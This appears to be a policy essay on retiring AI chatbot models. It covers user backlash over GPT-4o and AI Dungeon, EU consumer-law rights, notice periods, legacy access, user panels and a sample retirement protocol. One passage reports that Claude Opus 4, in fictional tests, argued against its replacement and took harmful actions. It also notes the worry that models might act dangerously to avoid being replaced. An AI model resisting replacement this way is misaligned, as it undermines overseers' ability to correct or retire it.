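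Fear of backlash may have delayed a safeguard in AI Dungeon. According to Wired, players pointed out in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude, the game's developer, banned players it caught creating such material, but did not introduce a filter until more than a year later, when OpenAI insisted. As late as February 2021, its chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police players' stories. He may have feared their reaction, but he also presented freedom as one of the game's strengths, and an effective filter would have been hard to build.

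Actual user backlash delayed the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the model to subscribers despite knowing its weaknesses, and anyone it harmed over the next six months might have been safer if the protest had failed. But safety routing was in place for most of that period, and nobody has shown how many people the delay harmed, if any.

Other decisions suggest that fear of user backlash does not always stop companies from adding safeguards. OpenAI introduced safety routing within two months of the largest protest it had faced, and Character.AI excluded minors even though it knew many were devoted to the app. Both companies were under pressure from lawsuits to add protections. Companies that depend on a few devoted subscribers and have not yet attracted a lawsuit or a regulator may be more likely to delay. Proving that fear of users caused a delay would require internal records, such as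 evidence that executives postponed a safety team's recommendation because they expected cancellations.

A company that expects a protest may make changes quietly. Latitude tested its filter without telling players, and OpenAI's router switched models without labelling the replies. Neither company has said it did this to avoid complaints. If that was Latitude's aim, it failed, because players noticed at once. The next day, the company admitted that its silence had surprised even the community's moderators.

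## Notice, choice and a say for users

AI Dungeon's players resented both the filter and finding out about it only when they triggered it. A company can often address complaints about how it introduced a safeguard without removing it. Wu's analysis of #keep4o posts gives a rough idea of what users wanted besides the model itself. Among posts that made a demand, 20 per cent asked for more control over which model people use, 12 per cent for fair notice, a workable transition or an adequate replacement, and 4 per cent for long-term preservation. Researchers know little about how well any remedy meets these requests.

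### Why accepting the terms is weak consent

Online services usually reserve the right in their terms to change the service, and users click to accept those terms. Their acceptance is poor evidence that they consent to any particular change. A woman who joined a companion app in May 2024 accepted the terms before she had a companion to lose, and before anyone at the company knew what it would change. When the company changes the app two years later, she can refuse only by leaving and giving up the history that made it valuable to her.

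German courts have twice rejected changes that Amazon made without customers' agreement. In 2022 Amazon raised the price of Prime under a clause in its terms. A higher court in Düsseldorf found the clause invalid because it let Amazon set prices without transparent criteria, and ruled that Amazon needed customers' express consent, according to heise online's *Invalid price increase*. In December 2025 a Munich court ruled against Amazon over the advertisements it had added to Prime Video. Amazon had emailed subscribers to say that they didn't need to do anything, and that they could avoid the advertisements by paying another €2.99 a month. *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026) reports that the court considered advertisement-free viewing an essential part of what customers had bought, and found no basis in the contract or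 the law for removing it unilaterally.

Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT to use GPT-4o could also make this argument, but it would be weaker. AI providers change which models they offer every few months, and a provider may have clearly reserved the right to retire them.

Requiring everyone's consent would also be unreasonable. OpenAI could not have fully withdrawn its flattering April 2025 update if each person who enjoyed the flattery had been able to refuse the change. Companies sometimes have to make changes that some users have not agreed to, so it matters what they owe those users.

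### What EU law gives a subscriber

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets out some of these duties for consumer contracts. Article 19 covers changes to a digital service that a company supplies over time. A company may always make the updates needed to keep the service up to the standard it owes the customer. It may go further only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
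- the customer pays nothing extra for the change;
- the company explains the change clearly.

If the change harms the customer's access or use in more than a minor way, she can also end the contract free of charge. The company must give her reasonable advance notice, in a form she can keep, such as an email, saying what will change, when, and that she may leave. She can leave within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. Article 22 of the directive makes these protections mandatory, so a company can't use its terms to remove them.

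Suppose Lena, a subscriber in Hamburg, paid €240 on 13 August for a year of a chatbot service and has talked to the same model most evenings since. On 29 January the company emails her to say it will retire the model on 13 February. If the right to leave applies, she has until 15 March to use it. If she leaves on 13 February, halfway through the year, she should get back about €120. A monthly subscriber would get back a few weeks' fees at most.

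The hardest question is whether Lena's loss is more than minor. The directive's preamble calls for an objective judgement based on the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its kind, so her grief alone would count for little. She would have a better case if the company had advertised its choice of models, or if the replacement couldn't do something she relied on. The meaning of "modification" is also debatable, and *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal study, lists it among the questions surrounding these rules. Removing one model from a menu probably qualifies, but closing the whole app looks more like ending the contract.

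Customers lose the right to leave if the company lets them keep the old version at no additional cost. Free legacy access would meet that condition, but the paid tier that the #Keep4o Community proposed probably would not. A company might also argue that Article 19 doesn't restrict a fix for dangerous replies, because the fix keeps the service up to standard. That argument is more plausible for a small correction than for removing a model the company still sells to developers.

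At best, Lena gets some money back. Article 19 doesn't require the company to keep running the model, so anything more is up to the company.

### Advance notice

Notice gives users time to try replacements, save conversations and say goodbye. Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. The most recent retirement notices on its list for developers gave 60 to 114 days' warning.

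A petition from May 2026, *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*, asked the company not to retire the model before its minimum date of 29 September, to give 60 days' notice, and then to keep it available permanently, for a fee if necessary. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that Sonnet 4.5 would leave the API on 30 November. That schedule met both requests about timing, but not the request for permanent access.

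Notice can't help much when users think the replacement is worse. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained that its successor, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A long notice period also keeps a harmful model in use for longer. Three months of last conversations could comfort or distress someone attached to a companion, and no study in these disputes has compared notice periods of different lengths.

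### Legacy access

Legacy access meets the demand for continuity most directly, because users keep the same model. Luka and OpenAI offered it to individuals only after protests. OpenAI says administrators of ChatGPT's enterprise and education workspaces can switch on older models for a limited transition period. Wu points out that large organisations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, while individuals usually can't.

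Anthropic made a more generous offer to individuals when it retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026. It said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its Claude app could keep using the model and that developers could request access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. The offer excluded free users, and Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

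The main obstacle to keeping an old model available is cost, because a company has to keep some machines ready for it however few people use it. If that minimum were, hypothetically, $150,000 a month, 50,000 users could cover it for $3 each, but 1,500 would have to pay $100 each. As users leave, the price rises for those who remain, who are probably the most attached to the model.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) also argues that running a model reliably can be surprisingly expensive. One reader of his post asked how Anthropic's account of the cost fitted with OpenAI offering roughly 100 models in its API. Another suggested restarting old models occasionally, and a third replied that this would cost almost as much as running them full-time. Some users might also find seeing a companion once a month harder than losing it.

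### Concern for users and concern for models

Anthropic's reasons for looking after retired models go beyond its users' interests. In its November 2025 commitments, it listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose models they could study. Models might also behave dangerously to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and took harmful actions when it had no other options. The fourth and most speculative drawback is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

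Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models also covers future models that it uses heavily inside the company. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on the answers. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, both of which Anthropic then produced.

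In its interviews, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic arranged for it to write weekly essays for a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

These measures serve different interests. Continued access helps people who rely on Opus 3, whether or not the model has experiences. The interviews and essays are partly for the model's sake, and that reason would remain even if no user missed it. Preserving the weights could serve both users and the model. It is a mistake to treat a user's grief as evidence that a model suffers, or a model's calm answers as a reason to neglect its users. Opus 3 wrote that it was at peace with its retirement, but a subscriber who depended on it might still have been upset.

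The interviews are also weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Anthropic concedes that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers, and the company also trained the model it interviews.

### Export, migration and support at the end

Users who lose a character can try to rebuild it elsewhere, but they need the persona text, the stored memories and the full conversations in a format that other software can read. The EU directive helps a little, because a consumer who ends a contract can ask for much of the content she created, apart from personal data, in a common machine-readable format. Privacy law covers personal data separately. During Doubao's three-month grace period, by contrast, users had to save their chats mostly by hand.

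Migration within one company's products is easier. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to compare the old and new models before the old one is retired, and to let the new one search past chats. Users can also ask Claude to review their favorite conversations and write instructions for itself. Anthropic admits that these methods "can only go so far".

Trying to save a character can also prolong the distress of losing it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used software to find about 86,500 Reddit posts that might concern the end of an AI relationship, and analysed about 800 closely. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to reverse it. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who saw the loss as final, or had ended the relationship themselves, seemed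 to move on more easily.

The evidence for this contrast is uneven. A summary table in the paper lists repeated attempts at repair under all seven patterns the team identified, including endings that users chose. People who end a relationship may also have been readier to let go beforehand.

If the contrast is real, companies should state plainly whether a model will return. This is awkward for Anthropic, which hopes to make its past models public again at some point. Some users may keep waiting because of that hope, even if the models never return.

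Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be disappointing. It recommends ChatGPT's personality settings and mentions crisis support in ChatGPT for people who need more help. This is some help, but it directs grieving users back to the product that replaced their companion.

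Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose more ambitious designs, in which the companion is a cloud because people know that clouds form and disperse. When a user contacts a friend despite her social anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending the AI relationship. It later shows her the social skills she has practised. These designs are illustrations and have not been tested as treatments, and they would suit some people badly. A housebound widow who wants company in the evenings may not think of that companionship as practice for anything. If the app congratulated her on finishing, it would impose a purpose she never chose.

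### Labels and opt-outs

Companies can address the complaint about hidden changes by disclosing them. Release notes are the easiest way to do this, and OpenAI's include changes to ChatGPT's manner, such as a GPT-5.3 Instant update that focused on tone and conversational flow. But someone whose companion is acting strangely is unlikely to look for release notes. A line in the chat could show which model answered and its version date.

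The date matters because a company can change a model substantially and keep its name. Developers can choose some dated versions that stay fixed, but even developers can't choose the last version of GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. Wu reports that OpenAI never published a dated copy of it, so the newest fixed version of GPT-4o is from November 2024.

With a label, users know about a safeguard but still can't decline it. A fair opt-out would require proof of age, a plain explanation of the risk, a decision made outside a crisis and an easy way to change one's mind. It would be appropriate for measures aimed at possible emotional reliance, such as rerouting affectionate messages, but not for the help offered when someone describes a suicide plan.

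Opt-outs have a weakness, because the most attached users would probably be the first to choose them. The company could ask users who opt out to renew the choice every few months, and show them how much time they had spent in the chat.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution. The petition *Let Users Choose* proposed that adults accept responsibility for their chats, but a waiver would give a company only limited protection. Many countries do not allow a consumer contract to exclude liability for a death caused by negligence, and the relatives who sue may not have signed it.

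### Releasing a retired model

Publishing a retired model's weights would meet the demand for permanent access, because no company could withdraw every copy. That demand became more urgent when OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the earliest in its API, to shut down on 23 October 2026. According to 量子位, the campaigner BlueBeba compares his request for the weights to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. He complains that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as too valuable to release.

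OpenAI's position is less contradictory than he suggests. When it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's voice and image features used similar base models, so publishing the weights might have exposed technology still in use. Mowshowitz also argues that releasing weights is not viable.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* suggests archives as one way to make a model's retirement easier for users. An independent archive could run GPT-4o for adults under agreed safeguards and correct those safeguards if they failed. The archive would need funding, and users would depend on another institution that might close.

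### Experts, user panels and public surveys

All these remedies leave the main decision with the company. Wu argues that users should have a formal role before a company makes major changes, partly because they learn things about a model from daily use that general tests can miss.

Expert panels can tell a company what dependence looks like and which replies make a crisis worse. OpenAI's expert council unanimously advised against adult mode, but it had no veto. Clinical expertise also doesn't settle whether an adult may accept a small risk for companionship she values.

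A panel of users could address that question. A company would need to choose members at random from current and former users, including casual ones, because volunteers would probably resemble the people who post under a hashtag. The members would need to see evidence of harm as well as testimonials, and the company would have to respond publicly to their advice.

For a broader consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the written rules in the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50 per cent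 agreement. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used both software and a researcher who read the responses to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want ChatGPT to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the software had missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

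The survey is a serious attempt to learn what people want from a chatbot, but it has little bearing on disputes about retiring models, because ranking replies can't show whether people think a company should keep an old one. Participants also judged examples in isolation, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could favour erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. The company is least likely to accept public proposals about its highest-level rules, and it later made its rule on emotional reliance one of them.

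### Legitimacy and popularity

A survey can measure whether a decision is popular. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they dislike it. Legitimacy depends on who decides, what evidence they consider, whether they hear from the people affected, and whether they apply their rules consistently.

OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update was a mistake, even though trial users liked it. GPT-4o's small following did not make the short notice of its retirement fair. A company can legitimately remove a well-loved feature if it shows that the feature is dangerous and gives its users a fair hearing. But a satisfied majority has no special right to end protections for a few people in danger.

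A random panel of users can easily leave out the people who most need protection. If 1 in 100 users has come to serious harm, a random panel of 40 would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The panel therefore needs reserved places to bring in evidence that random selection would miss, but the people who hold those places should not have a veto.

Parents usually speak for minors, and they should have a say about spending or late-night use. But they may poorly represent the interests of a teenager who confides in a chatbot about trouble at home. An independent charity could run a youth panel that doesn't require members to disclose their own chats.

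People who have recovered from a manic episode can weigh evidence on a panel, which someone in the middle of one can't be expected to do. They can also describe which interruptions they were later glad of, and clinicians can add what they know about patients who did not recover.

Bereaved families have seen the results of a failure firsthand, but many are suing, so lawyers on both sides will limit what the families can discuss. An independent chair could take their evidence in writing. The chair should also look for people who believe a chatbot kept them alive, because neither the families' evidence nor the company's incident reports can represent their experience.

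### Published reasons and appeals

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise OpenAI's approach. For example, a user can compare how ChatGPT responds to affection with the Spec's rule on it. But the Spec governs how models behave, so it is little help in judging when OpenAI should retire a model.

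A useful explanation of a model's retirement would give its aim, the evidence, the narrower measures the company rejected and a date for reviewing the decision. It would answer much of the #keep4o campaign's demand for accountability. Such candour is legally risky, because plaintiffs could use a company's statement that it retired a model for mishandling suicidal users as evidence against it. An independent reviewer could examine the full evidence and publish a summary, though a court might still order the company to hand over the rest.

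An appeal works best when the company may have misjudged one person, for example by mistaking an adult for a teenager. Retiring a model affects everyone who uses it, so an individual appeal can win only extra time or help. That could still matter to a disabled user who has built a daily routine around the model and needs two more months to change it. The person hearing the appeal should be independent of the original decision and able to grant the extension.

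### A protocol for one retirement

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) observes that few norms or rules require companies to help users when a companion closes, and that a company could plan for the closure. For example, a hypothetical company wants to replace Larch, a model that 200,000 people use each week, with another model, Rowan, because Larch costs too much to run. The periods below are suggestions, since there is little evidence on how long each step should last.

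| Step | Ordinary retirement | Urgent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reviews the evidence and plan | 30 days before the announcement | Within 14 days after the change |
| Company gives reasons and says whether the change is final | 90 days before closing | On the day of the change |
| Users try both models side by side | For all 90 days | Only where the danger does not arise |
| Users export characters and chats | From the announcement until 90 days after closing | From the day of the change, for at least 90 days |
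| Trained staff support users | From the announcement until 90 days after closing | Immediately, with extra staff |
| Company refunds prepaid fees on request | Within 14 days | Within 14 days |
| Users appeal | For more time, with an answer in 14 days | Against a mistaken flag, with an answer in 2 days |
| Company staggers the closing date by lottery | Half of users keep Larch for 30 more days | No lottery |
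| Independent reviewer reports | 90 days after the last users lose Larch | Within 30 days |

In the ordinary case, the company tells users that it is retiring Larch because of the cost and that the model will not come back. Everyone gets at least 90 days' notice, and the lottery gives half of them an extra 30 days with Larch. Volunteers in both halves answer questions about their mood, sleep and time with friends. If those who lose Larch first do worse during the extra 30 days, the company has better evidence of harm than angry or grateful posts could provide.

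Suppose that 40 days after the announcement, new tests show that Larch gives dangerous replies in 12 of 1,000 conversations about suicide, compared with one in 1,000 for Rowan. The company should start sending such conversations to Rowan that day, with a visible label on each reply, and keep the rest of the timetable unchanged. It can't wait for the panel or give advance notice. A lottery would be wrong, because the company would knowingly leave half of the people at risk with the more dangerous model.

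If the company can't reliably identify the dangerous conversations, it may have to withdraw Larch from everyone at once. Users would then lose their remaining time with the model, but they should still get an explanation, their chats, their refunds and help from a person. They would need that help more than usual, because they would have had no chance to prepare.

A company could misuse this procedure by calling a cost cut an emergency. The person who declares the emergency should therefore have no responsibility for Larch's budget, and should record the evidence before the company acts. The independent reviewer then has 30 days to decide whether the danger was real. If the reviewer finds it was not, the company must restore Larch for the 50 days its users had left.
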